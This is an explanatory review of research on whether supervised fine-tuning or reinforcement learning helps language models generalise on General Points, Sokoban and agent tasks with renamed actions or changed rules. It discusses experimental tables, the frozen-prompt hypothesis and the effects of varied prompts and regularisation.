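General Points can be made harder without changing its size. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses hands ranked by how well people do on them. The training and in-distribution hands come from the first 900 in the ranking, and the out-of-distribution test uses the next 100. All the hands have the same format, four numbers from 1 to 13. However, hands that are hard for people may not be hard for a language model.

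### New labels and new laws

Researchers often describe instruction variants as changes to the rules. In these experiments that means new names or values stated in the prompt, while the laws of the game stay fixed. For Sokoban the distinction can be written down exactly. Let $T(s,a)$ be the board that results from action $a$ in position $s$, and let $\lambda(w)$ be the action that the word $w$ stands for. When the model answers $w$, the next board is

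$$s' = T(s, \lambda(w))$$

Renaming the moves in Sokoban changes $\lambda$ but not $T$. Success on these instruction variants therefore shows that a model uses the names it is given, but not that it could work out the consequences of different movement rules. In General Points, the card values change, but the four operations and the target of 24 stay the same.

The navigation task that Chu and colleagues use alongside General Points relabels actions in a more complex way. The model follows written directions through city streets. In training it turns by compass direction, such as north or southwest, and in the test it has to answer with left, right, slightly left or slightly right. A turn to the north becomes "right" if the model is facing west and "left" if it is facing east, so a fixed list of substitutions can't convert the old answers into the new ones. The streets and the route are unchanged,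 but the model has to keep track of its heading.

### What happens when the laws change?

Sokoban's rules are easy to change in code. The Python package *gym-sokoban*, available on PyPI, includes a version in which the player can pull boxes as well as push them. Every move can then be undone, and the package description rates this version as easier. A box against the wall of the small board in the previous section would no longer be stuck, since the player could pull it back.

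This version would be a poor test on ordinary boards because they can still be solved by pushing alone. A model could ignore the new rule that allows pulling and still score well. The test would need boards on which the box starts against a wall and has to be pulled away.

Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) offer a more general tool, *PuzzleJAX*, which runs games written in the PuzzleScript language. Sokoban's pushing rule is a single line of PuzzleScript, so it is easy to edit. They suggest a game called Okosban, in which a crate moves when the player steps away from it, and expect language models to find it particularly difficult, but they report no results for it.

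Models without fine-tuning also played another variant of Sokoban, in which three crates in a line disappear. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, won 50% of its ordinary games and 25% of its games with the extra rule. The rule may have little to do with this gap, because the levels were different too. People who solved them needed an average of 32 moves in the ordinary game and 88 in the variant, and the models had a limit of 100 moves.

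In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players change the rules by pushing blocks that carry words. Lining up the blocks to read FLAG IS WIN, for example, creates a rule, and pushing them apart cancels it. In *Baba is LLM*, van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on general reasoning problems, on 289 questions about the game and on 15 solved levels. The models became better at analysing a level but not significantly better at finding a solution. Because they had so few solved levels to learn from, this result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve. The study also did not compare performance under familiar and new rules, as an out-of-distribution test would.

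Wang and colleagues changed the payoffs in a much simpler game, where the model picks one of two options named after professions. In training, the engineer was a riskier choice than the teacher and had a higher payoff. In the tests, the options were a librarian and a trader. The model succeeded 100% of the time when the payoffs fitted the usual associations of the two jobs, but only 67.6% when they were reversed, compared with about 50% for guessing.

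### A new target number

In General Points, the obvious rule to change is the target number. Chu and colleagues' software accepts any positive whole number, but they kept the target at 24 in all their experiments. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried 42 in *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*. They fine-tuned three Llama models on 20 hands with a target of 24, using a method that trains a model to produce answers in proportion to their reward, so that it finds several solutions instead of settling on one. Each model then had 20 attempts at each of 50 problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The figures below are averages over the nine sampling settings the paper reports.

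| Model size | Target 24, before | Target 24, after | Target 42, before | Target 42, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.2% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 17.1% | 34.0% | 19.3% | 18.0% |
| 8 billion | 20.9% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 35.3% |

Training raised success by 14 to 18 percentage points on the old target, 24. On the new target, 42, the smallest model gained five points and the other two hardly changed. The score after training is misleading by itself. The largest model then did slightly better on 42 than on 24, but it had done just as well on 42 before training. Gupta and colleagues point out that more hands have a solution for 42 than for 24.

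The experiment is small and does not include SFT or ordinary RL for comparison. The test data may also contain errors, because the two sample solutions the paper prints for the hand 6, 6, 6, 6 actually give 6 and 12. Still, the experiment directly tests whether practice at making one number helps with making another, and most of the benefit did not carry over.

Training on a single target may be part of the reason, since the model never needs to read a number that is always 24. *Offline Learning and Forgetting* instead uses Countdown, a related game in which the target varies between problems. Its 500,000 training problems cover many targets between 10 and 100, and its test uses targets left out of training, including 24. The model has to read the target from the start, so an unseen target is a much smaller change than the move from 24 to 42.

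## What did the first General Points experiments find?

In January 2025, Chu and colleagues released a study that shaped the dispute over SFT and RL. They took a model that could already play General Points a little, trained one copy further with RL and another with SFT, and tested both with the jack, queen and king counting as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. The extra RL raised the success rate under the new values, and the extra SFT lowered it. They based their claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises on this contrast.

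### One starting model, two kinds of further training

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which Meta released in 2024. The model has 11 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. According to the notes with their code, they used the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

They first gave this model some SFT on the game, with all face cards worth 10, so that it would answer in the required JSON format. Two runs then started from the resulting checkpoint, one continuing with SFT and the other switching to PPO. Both kept the same card values and updated all the model's parameters. The text and image versions of the game each had their own starting checkpoint.

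The SFT was answer-only, and its examples contained no failed attempts.

The PPO run gave the model the same five attempts and feedback as the tests. For example, if the model has the ace, 3, king and 6 and first writes (1 + 6) × 3 + 10, which is 31, it loses one point and sees the checker's message that the formula is incorrect. If it then writes 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1, it earns five points and the hand ends.

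From the second attempt onwards, the tests used a kind of prompt that the RL model had seen in training but the SFT model had not.

Chu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal computation. By their estimate, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $6N$ arithmetic operations to train on a token and $2N$ to process one without training. RL also has to generate the attempts it learns from, and they put this extra work at six tokens for every token of training. The cost per training token is then

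$$\text{SFT: } 6N \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } 6N + 6\times 2N = 18N$$

For the same computation, an SFT run can therefore train on three times as many tokens. Equal computation is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it also gives the SFT model three times as much additional training text in which a king is worth 10. If prolonged SFT harms out-of-distribution generalisation, as Jin and colleagues later argued, this puts SFT at a disadvantage that a shorter run would have avoided.

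### Scores under the new card values

The table gives the share of hands that each model solved within five attempts.

| Test | Shared start | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Old card values, images of red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

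Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on General Points and two other tasks, using the same Llama model and a Qwen model. The final RL models again did much better than the final SFT models, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, at least for late SFT checkpoints.

RL's gain was small, and most of its final lead over SFT came from SFT's losses. On text cards, RL gained 3.5 points and SFT lost 8.1, leaving them 11.6 points apart. On card images, SFT's loss accounts for 5.6 of the 8.6 points between them. The two tests with new card values are therefore better evidence that long SFT erodes an ability the model had at the start than that RL builds a new one. With a few hundred test hands, a gain of 3.5 points could also be partly luck.

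Most of the improvement from RL did not carry over to the new card values either. In an appendix table, Jin and colleagues report gains on text cards of 15.3 points under the old values and 3.5 points under the new ones, so less than a quarter of the improvement carried over. For card images, the gains were 27.4 and 3.0 points, so about a ninth carried over. Some of this shortfall may be because the new-value tests included numbers the model had not seen in training.

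The absolute scores are very low. Even after RL, the model failed 85% of the text hands with five attempts at each. If $P$ is the success rate over five attempts and the attempts are independent, the success rate of a single attempt is

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/5}$$

This gives 2.4% for the starting model, 0.7% after further SFT and 3.2% after RL. These figures are rough, because the model can see its earlier failures and so real attempts are not independent. They suggest that a first attempt under the new values nearly always failed, whichever method the model had trained with.

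The lack of written reasoning probably explains much of this result. Lin and colleagues later trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the game and tested it under the same new values with one attempt per hand. It solved none of the hands after answer-only SFT, 86% after SFT on chains of thought, and 76% after a short warm start on chains of thought followed by RL. Chu and colleagues compared SFT and RL only in models that answered almost at once, so their experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare when a model reasons first.

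A faulty prompt is a less likely explanation. Jin and colleagues say they use the same prompt format, and in their printed template a setting fills in the face-card rule beside the answer format. This suggests that the contradiction about face cards in the sample prompt is only a mistake in the printed example.

### Black cards and red cards

For the colour test, Chu and colleagues trained the model on pictures of spades and clubs and tested it on hearts and diamonds, with the king still counting as 10. RL raised the success rate on red cards by 17.6 percentage points and SFT lowered it by 9.9, so most of the difference in this test comes from RL's gain.

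Success on this test depends on arithmetic as well as colour. The card values stay the same, so a model that gets better at arithmetic on black cards will also solve more of the red hands whose cards it can read. Chu and colleagues therefore measured separately how often the model identified all the cards. As training went on, RL improved both card recognition and the success rate, while SFT made both worse.

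The paper describes the better recognition as a by-product of RL's ability to generalise, but the reward in the image version also deducts 1.5 points whenever the model misreads the cards, so RL was training recognition directly. The abstract says that RL generalises "especially when trained with an outcome-based reward", meaning a reward for the final result. The experiments do not compare different kinds of reward, and the reward used with images is not purely outcome-based because it includes the penalty for misreading.

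With images, SFT also did poorly on the version it was trained on. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), in some cases freezing the image-processing parts of the network. None exceeded a 30% success rate. For RL, they tried two learning rates and report that finding a suitable one took little effort.

SFT on card images did badly on both the training version and the changed one. This is not a clear case of memorisation, because a model that had memorised its training data should do well on the training version and badly only on the changed one. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT concentrates on the formula tokens, because they are more numerous, and neglects the tokens that identify the cards.

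Another possible reason is the way SFT works. During SFT the model predicts each token of the formula after the correct list of cards, even if it would have misread one. Training therefore penalises a misreading only lightly, but in a test the wrong card goes into the formula and makes the answer wrong. In RL the model builds on its own list of cards, so when it misreads one it usually misses the reward for a correct formula and also receives the penalty.

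### The navigation task

The contrast was much sharper in the navigation task, V-IRL. When the models had to answer with left and right instead of compass directions, the starting model chose the right action 80.8% of the time. RL raised this to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. Another test used street photographs and 18 routes in nine cities, with the same direction words as in training. The starting model completed 3 routes. After training on New York routes, the SFT model completed 2 and the RL model 14.

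### More attempts at each hand

Chu and colleagues also varied how many attempts the model could make during RL on text cards. They kept the total computation the same and measured how much the success rate rose under the new card values.

| Attempts allowed per hand | Gain under the new card values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 points |
| 3 | 2.15 points |
| 5 | 2.99 points |
| 10 | 5.99 points |

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* concludes that more rounds of checking help RL to generalise. The feedback could well have this effect, because a model that first counts the king as 10 learns that its formula is wrong and may then go back to the rule in the prompt. However, the checker's message in the printed examples does not identify the mistake, so the model has to find it itself.

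The scoring method could produce much the same pattern. A hand counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so a small improvement per attempt can raise the score more when the model gets more attempts. Suppose RL raises the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 1.5%, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per hand, the score rises by half a percentage point. With ten, it rises by about 4.5 points, from 9.6% to 14.0%. If the number of attempts in the tests matched the number in training, much of the apparent benefit of extra checking could come from this effect. Testing all four models with the same number of attempts would show how much.

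When RL allowed the model only one attempt at each hand, with no chance to revise, it barely helped with the new card values, raising the score by 0.48 points. This matters for the claim that RL generalises. With five attempts, the gain was 3.5 points in the main experiment and 2.99 in this one, so a difference of half a point between runs tells us little.

### RL without SFT, and after too much of it

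Chu and colleagues also ran RL on the Llama model without any SFT on the game first, and the model did not improve in any run. It tended to write long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer, so there was nothing useful to reward. In one example in the paper, it started writing a Python program to search all the combinations and ran out of space before finishing.

Chu and colleagues attribute the failure of RL without SFT to the model's poor instruction-following, and point out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had succeeded with RL alone on a different model. Their wording about SFT became stronger between versions of the paper. In the first abstract they call SFT "still helpful" for RL, while in the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference held in July 2025, they say it "remains essential". They are more cautious in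 the notes with the code, where they say that other models might not need SFT.

RL also did not restore an ability that the model had lost through too much SFT. Chu and colleagues tested this on the navigation task with street photographs, not on General Points. They started RL from a checkpoint that further SFT had overfitted so badly that fewer than 1% of its actions were correct when the prompt asked for left and right. In a published example of this kind of failure, the prompt allows only left, right, slightly left and slightly right, but the model answers "northwest".

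This could happen because RL also trained the model with compass directions, and in that version "northwest" is often the correct answer and earns the full reward. The reward therefore doesn't discourage a model from always answering with compass directions. RL can reinforce the habit of reading the permitted answers if the model still has it, but once the habit is gone, nothing in the training version requires it.

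### Does the fault lie in SFT or in its data?

The SFT examples in the main experiment contained only perfect first answers, and this narrow data might have explained the poor results. Chu and colleagues tested this possibility on text cards by running SFT on "sub-optimal trajectories", examples whose prompts include earlier wrong answers and the checker's messages about them. For the ace, 3, king and 6, the prompt might contain the failed formula (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 and a message that it is incorrect, and the model would be trained to answer with a correct formula.

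These examples were more varied and resembled the prompts the model would see in a test with several attempts, but the success rate under the new card values still fell. Chu and colleagues took this as evidence that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data".

In this experiment, the SFT model still had trouble with the new values when it had practice with feedback. This answers one objection, that its trouble was simply due to a lack of such practice.

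But the conclusion about SFT in general goes much further than the experiment. The record of mistakes and messages in the prompt changed, but the text of the rule stayed fixed, with the jack, queen and king counting as 10 in every example, and the answers still contained no written reasoning. A model can fit such data perfectly without using the sentence about card values, however many failed attempts follow it. Lin and colleagues argue that SFT fails under new instructions because of this fixed wording. To show that the fault lies in SFT itself, an experiment would also have to vary the rule during training and find that SFT still failed on card values it had not been trained on.

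Later work on other properties of the data also counts against the conclusion. Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised as well as RL when both methods were allowed the same total number of sampled answers, and better than RL when the SFT data also came from a careful mix of sources. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that training on hard examples greatly reduced out-of-distribution performance in models that take both images and text. SFT on examples selected by difficulty did better than RL on the paper's out-of-distribution tests.

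## Did the models lose the skill, or ignore the new instructions?

A model that solves ordinary Sokoban boards but none with renamed moves may be unable to plan when the prompt looks unfamiliar, or it may plan correctly but answer in the old words. The success rate is zero in both cases. Lin and colleagues ran tests to separate these explanations. They found clear evidence that the models could still solve the Sokoban boards. The General Points results are less clear, and they are hardest to explain for the rule that started the dispute, which makes face cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

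### One prompt for every example

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the runs that reproduce the failure, both models trained on answers alone. They went through the 3,981 Sokoban examples and the 10,000 General Points examples 15 times in batches of 128, or roughly 470 updates for Sokoban and 1,170 for General Points.

Only the board varied between Sokoban prompts, and the text around it, including the list of permitted answers, stayed the same. In the General Points prompts, only the hand varied, and face cards always counted as 10.

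For each method, the paper reports the checkpoint with the best average score over the training version and the variants. Choosing a checkpoint by its test results slightly inflates the scores. A score of zero describes only that checkpoint, and success on the instruction variants typically rose briefly before it collapsed.

### Right moves in the wrong words

To see what was going wrong, Lin and colleagues measured how often the models' answers were valid. In the version of Sokoban with numbered moves, any answer from 1 to 4 is valid, even if it pushes the box into a corner. In General Points, an answer is valid if it uses the prompt's values for the face cards and contains a legal formula, even if the result is not 24.

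Validity was high at the start of training and then fell rapidly. The models could follow the new instructions before they learned to play well, and they stopped following them as they learned. Only Qwen on General Points kept a moderate level of validity.

Low validity alone doesn't prove that the models could still plan, because a model confused by an unfamiliar prompt would also give invalid answers. The paper therefore adds "fake" environments, which give the new instructions but score answers by the old ones. In the fake version of numbered Sokoban, the prompt lists 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the possible answers, but the program accepts only Up, Down, Left and Right. A model that follows the prompt scores zero, while one that ignores the listed answers and plays as it did in training should score about as well as on ordinary boards.

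| Model and game | Training version | New instructions, new scoring | New instructions, old scoring (fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, General Points | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, General Points | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |

In Sokoban, both models' scores barely dropped when answers using the old words were accepted, because the models still found the right moves but gave them the old names. A few lines of code to convert the words to numbers, such as "Up" to "1", would have raised Qwen's score with numbered moves from zero to about 93% without further training.

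Llama's 68% on General Points follows the same pattern but supports a weaker conclusion. Llama kept counting a king as 10 and solved the hand on that basis, which is a different arithmetic problem from the one in the prompt. Translating the answer can't make it correct, because the new value usually requires a different formula. The fake environment shows that Llama ignored the new value, but not whether it could have solved the new hand.

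Qwen's scores on General Points don't fit this explanation. If Qwen had used the new card values in some answers and the old values in the rest, and solved 61% of hands either way, it would have needed to use the new values about 38% of the time to score 23% under the new rule. The other 62% of its answers would have given it a score of about 38% in the fake environment, but it scored 1% there, so it was not simply switching between the two rules. Perhaps it often read the new values correctly, as its moderate validity suggests, but failed to find a formula for them.

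Xie and colleagues suspect that models ignored the new definition in puzzles where knights always lie, but their results leave a similar ambiguity. Scoring the answers as if knights still told the truth would be equivalent to using a fake environment, and a high score would support their suspicion.

### Why a fixed prompt can have this effect

Lin and colleagues propose that when the instructions never change during training, the model learns to map the board straight to a word and ignore the instructions. They call this explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

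The reasoning is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the board, $a^*(s)$ a good move on it, and $n_c(a)$ the name that the instructions $c$ give to the move $a$. The training instructions are $c_0$. Consider two ways of answering:

$$\text{reading: } n_c(a^*(s)) \qquad\qquad \text{habit: } n_{c_0}(a^*(s))$$

In training, the instructions $c$ are always $c_0$, so reading them and answering from habit give the same answer on every example and have the same loss. The answers differ only when the instructions change. For example, if the good move is up and the prompt has renamed it 1, reading the instructions gives "1" and habit gives "Up".

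This explains why training doesn't encourage the models to read the instructions, but not quite why they stopped, since they started with high validity and could have kept it without doing worse in training. They probably stopped because each update makes the four old names more probable after a prompt almost identical to the test prompt, and no training example has the opposite effect.

Answering from habit should do no harm when a new wording leaves the correct answers unchanged, and it could even make a model look more robust. The results of Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fit this prediction. Choi trained Qwen3 models with a single fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction, keeping the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" throughout. Choi measured sensitivity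 as the standard deviation of a model's score across the paraphrases. SFT reduced it by roughly 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the model with 8 billion showed no reliable change.

Stable scores under paraphrase are poor evidence that a model uses its instructions, because a model that had stopped using them would score the same under every paraphrase and pass Choi's test perfectly. The smaller models may have become steadier for this reason, or because they had learned the task better. Renaming the labels would distinguish between these explanations, as renaming the moves does in Sokoban.

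The argument applies to RL as well as SFT. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) extends it to models that call software tools. If the set of tools stays fixed during training, a model that reads each tool's description makes the same calls as one that relies on a familiar name, so both earn the same reward in RL. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) had earlier found that models trained with RL on one formulation of the prompt succeeded with it but failed with others that carried the same information. Fixed prompts are therefore a risk in both SFT and RL, though not necessarily an equal one.

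### Varying the instructions in training

If fixed instructions cause the failure, varying them should prevent it. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four words from a list of random words to replace Up, Down, Left and Right, and the prompt stated which word meant which move. The examples had the same kinds of boards and good moves as before, and the answers still contained no reasoning.

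A model can't rely on a fixed word for each move with such data, because a word that meant "up" in one example may mean "left" in another or not appear at all. Even a model that picked out the four permitted words but ignored their meanings could do no better than give each a probability of ¼, for a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, per choice of word. A model that used the meanings and identified the right move could bring the loss close to zero, so training now favours using the meanings given in the instructions.

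| Sokoban, answer-only SFT | Training version | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama, fixed prompt | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

This strongly supports the hypothesis for Sokoban. Only the names in the training data changed, not the training method, yet success on renamed boards rose from zero to nearly the level of ordinary boards. The fake score fell to zero, as expected if the models no longer used the old names. The models were trained with words as names but also handled digits, letters and punctuation marks, so they had learned more than a longer list of names.

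Qwen's success rate on ordinary boards fell by seven points. It had more to learn from its examples, since it had to find the move and look up the move's name. Llama's success rate changed by only one point.

In General Points, Lin and colleagues varied the values of the face cards. In some examples the jack, queen and king were all worth 8, or all worth 9, and in others they had consecutive values such as 7, 8 and 9. The prompt always stated the values.

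| General Points, answer-only SFT | Training version | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompt | 61% | 23% | 25% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 70% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama, fixed prompt | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 72% | 10% | 6% | 0% |

Both models did much better when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. Llama had solved none of these hands with a fixed prompt, and now solved about two thirds of them. Counting every face card as 7 was not entirely new to the models, because the jack had been worth 7 in some training examples. But counting every face card as 5 was further from the examples the paper gives, and Qwen did just as well with that rule.

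These gains probably have other causes besides better reading of the prompt. Success under the ordinary rule also rose, by 17 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama, although a model with a fixed prompt did not need to read that rule to apply it. Varying the rules also gives the model a wider mix of hands for practising arithmetic, because many of the tens become sevens, eights and nines.

This would also explain why Qwen improved by almost 50 points on the hands with face cards worth 5, even though its fake score had given no sign that it was still using the old values. If Qwen's errors were partly arithmetic, a wider mix of numbers would help. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the face cards at 10 and giving the model the same variety of numbers on plain number cards.

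### Card values above 10

The results are quite different when the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, the rule on which Chu and colleagues based their case against SFT. Varied prompts raise Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. When every face card counts as 12, the scores reach only 9% and 10%.

Lin and colleagues write that prompt diversity "effectively resolves the instruction-following failures" of the earlier work. That may be true of instruction-following in the narrow sense. With varied prompts, neither model scores anything in the fake environment, so neither seems to be still using the old values. But more than nine in ten hands still go unsolved under the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, so varied prompts do not repair their result, although the quoted claim could easily be read that way.

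The new numbers are the more likely obstacle. None of the training rules the paper describes gives a card a value above 10. In the Larger Number test, which has cards from 14 to 19 but no new face-card rule, the fixed-prompt models solve 2% of hands. Training with varied prompts raises this to 3% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

Teaching a model to read the new card values therefore has little visible effect if the model can't do the arithmetic they require. The low scores that Chu and colleagues reported also can't show how much of the failure was due to ignored instructions, because even a model that followed the instructions would probably have done badly.

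A fixed prompt is not always enough to cause the failure. Qwen, like Llama, solved 86% of the hands under the 11-12-13 rule after SFT on chains of thought, even though every training example used the usual prompt. In General Points at least, the failure depends on combining a fixed prompt with answers that contain no reasoning.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The models could follow new instructions before fine-tuning, so another possible remedy is to limit how much fine-tuning changes them. Lin and colleagues tried two penalties, each added to the ordinary SFT loss:

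$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, \lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2$$

Here "ref" marks the model before fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, on the left, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones. The L2 penalty, on the right, adds up the squared change in each parameter. These runs went through the data five times instead of 15.

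| Sokoban, answer-only SFT | Training version | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no penalty | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama, KL, α = 0.5 | 78% | 9% | 44% | 77% | 13% |
| Llama, L2, α = 0.5 | 77% | 48% | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen, no penalty | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen, KL, α = 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen, L2, α = 0.05 | 99% | 17% | 67% | 12% | 1% |
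| Qwen, L2, α = 0.5 | 84% | 36% | 48% | 23% | 0% |

The L2 penalty preserved some of the ability to use new names, which supports the idea that fine-tuning erodes an ability the models had at the start. But it usually lowered scores on ordinary boards. With the strongest penalty, both models lost 15 points on those boards and still did much worse on renamed boards than after training with varied prompts.

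A mild L2 penalty gave Qwen the best trade-off, with a score of 67% on numbered moves and no loss on ordinary boards. Its fake score was only 1%, but it still failed on about a third of the numbered boards under both sets of names. As with Qwen on General Points, a fake score near zero does not prove that a model follows the new instructions well.

The KL results need more caution because the published Sokoban table has the same eight figures for Llama and Qwen at strengths of 0.05 and 0.1, which is hardly possible for two different models. The figures look more like Llama's, whose fake score would then go from 83% without a penalty to 90%, 33% and 13% as the penalty grows. Qwen's would go from 98% to 90%, 33% and then 88%, which makes little sense. That leaves one usable KL result for Qwen, at the highest strength, where the penalty barely helped with renamed moves.

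Lin and colleagues define the KL penalty over the training examples, which may explain its weakness. It compares the new model with the original only after the usual prompt, so it doesn't directly limit what the model does when the prompt renames the moves. The L2 penalty restrains the parameters, which are the same for every prompt.

In General Points, neither penalty helped nearly as much as varied prompts. Llama's best results were 17% with face cards worth 5 and 25% with face cards worth 7, and its success under the ordinary rule fell from 71% to 56%. Qwen never gained more than two percentage points on either variant. With the strongest L2 penalty, the two models solved only 15% and 10% of ordinary hands, so they had barely learned the game.

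According to the paper, the penalties also hurt performance on harder puzzles, because those puzzles require a larger change to the model. That holds for Qwen, whose success on 10×10 boards with one box fell from 56% to 41% under the strongest L2 penalty. But weaker penalties helped Llama on the same boards. An L2 penalty of 0.05, for example, raised its success rate from 38% to 50%.

### Renamed actions outside the two games

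In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the fixed-prompt explanation beyond puzzles, on models that act as agents, for example by shopping online or querying a database. They renamed the actions in 16 environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols, and kept a full description of what each action did. The scores below, out of 100, are for Qwen3-8B before and after SFT on recorded sessions.

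| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training made the model slightly better with the old names and clearly worse with new ones. In WebShop, nearly all of the improvement carried over to the new names. WebShop itself can't explain this, because the score of AgentLM-14B, an older model trained on different sessions, fell there from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols.

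The agents' mistakes resemble those in Sokoban. When "go to" became "navigate to" in ALFWorld, a trained agent kept writing "go to", even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. Untrained agents almost never used the old names. Unlike the Sokoban models, these agents trained on whole sessions in several environments, so the habit doesn't come from training on one small puzzle with four possible answers.

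Gu and colleagues also measured the habit by offering the old name and a synonym side by side. For each task, they counted how often the agent used each name, added one to both counts, and divided the old name's count by the synonym's. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios, where 1 indicates no preference. The largest AgentLM model had a mean ratio of 9.91 in ALFWorld and 0.93 in WebShop, but replacing the old names lowered its task performance by an average of 10 points in ALFWorld and 49 in WebShop. An agent may therefore use either name when it sees both, but perform badly without the familiar one. The ratio is also 1 when an agent uses neither name, so it can hide a complete failure.

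Tajdini and colleagues doubt that training on varied names, the obvious remedy here too, goes far enough. They argue that it only widens the range of changes a model can handle, because training still scores each version of the prompt separately. The model could still fail on a kind of change that was absent from its training data. They propose showing the model two versions of the same task and adding a penalty when it gives different probabilities to equivalent actions. In Sokoban, this would mean comparing the probability of "Up" under the usual prompt with that of "1" under the numbered one. In their tool-use experiments, kinds of change absent from training lowered an ordinary trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and the penalty recovered 10.5%.

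The Sokoban results are more encouraging than this argument suggests, because models that practised with random words as action names could also handle digits and symbols. However, all of these changes replace four names with four others in the same place in the prompt. A prompt that added a fifth, useless action, or explained the moves in a paragraph instead of a list, would be a harder test of whether the models had learned to read instructions in general.

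## Does the skill carry over to larger boards and more cards?

Models trained on varied prompts learned to use new names for the moves, but barely improved on card values above 10. Lin and colleagues therefore also trained models on chains of thought, with fixed or varied prompts, and tested every model on the difficulty variants. Training still used only 6×6 boards with one box and hands of four cards.

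| Model and training | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer-only | 64% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen, answer-only, varied prompts | 53% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 53% | 57% | 28% | 80% | 26% |
| Qwen, chain of thought, varied prompts | 74% | 58% | 40% | 84% | 29% |
| Llama, answer-only | 53% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
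| Llama, answer-only, varied prompts | 47% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama, chain of thought | 60% | 58% | 24% | 80% | 18% |
| Llama, chain of thought, varied prompts | 67% | 58% | 30% | 82% | 23% |

Chains of thought helped most on hands with an unfamiliar number, from 14 to 19, where they raised both models from 2% to 80%. Lin and colleagues write that the strongest improvements in General Points came on the "most combinatorially challenging" versions, but that doesn't quite fit the figures. A hand with a 16 has no more possible formulas than a hand with a 6. Five-card hands do have more formulas to search, yet the gain on them was at most a third of the gain on hands with unfamiliar numbers.

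In Sokoban, the gains were largest with two boxes. On 6×6 boards with two boxes, Qwen gained 22 percentage points and Llama gained 28. On the larger board with one box, Llama gained only 7 points and Qwen lost 11.

### Did reasoning really make Qwen worse on larger boards?

Answer-only training probably doesn't beat chains of thought by much on larger boards. In the shorter answer-only run that served as the baseline for the penalties, Qwen solved 56% of the larger one-box boards, only three points more than with chains of thought. The same change in training length moved Llama from 53% to 38%, so gaps of about ten points between single runs are weak evidence. Chance adds further uncertainty. If each test had 100 boards, the difference between 64% and 53% would have a standard error of about seven points.

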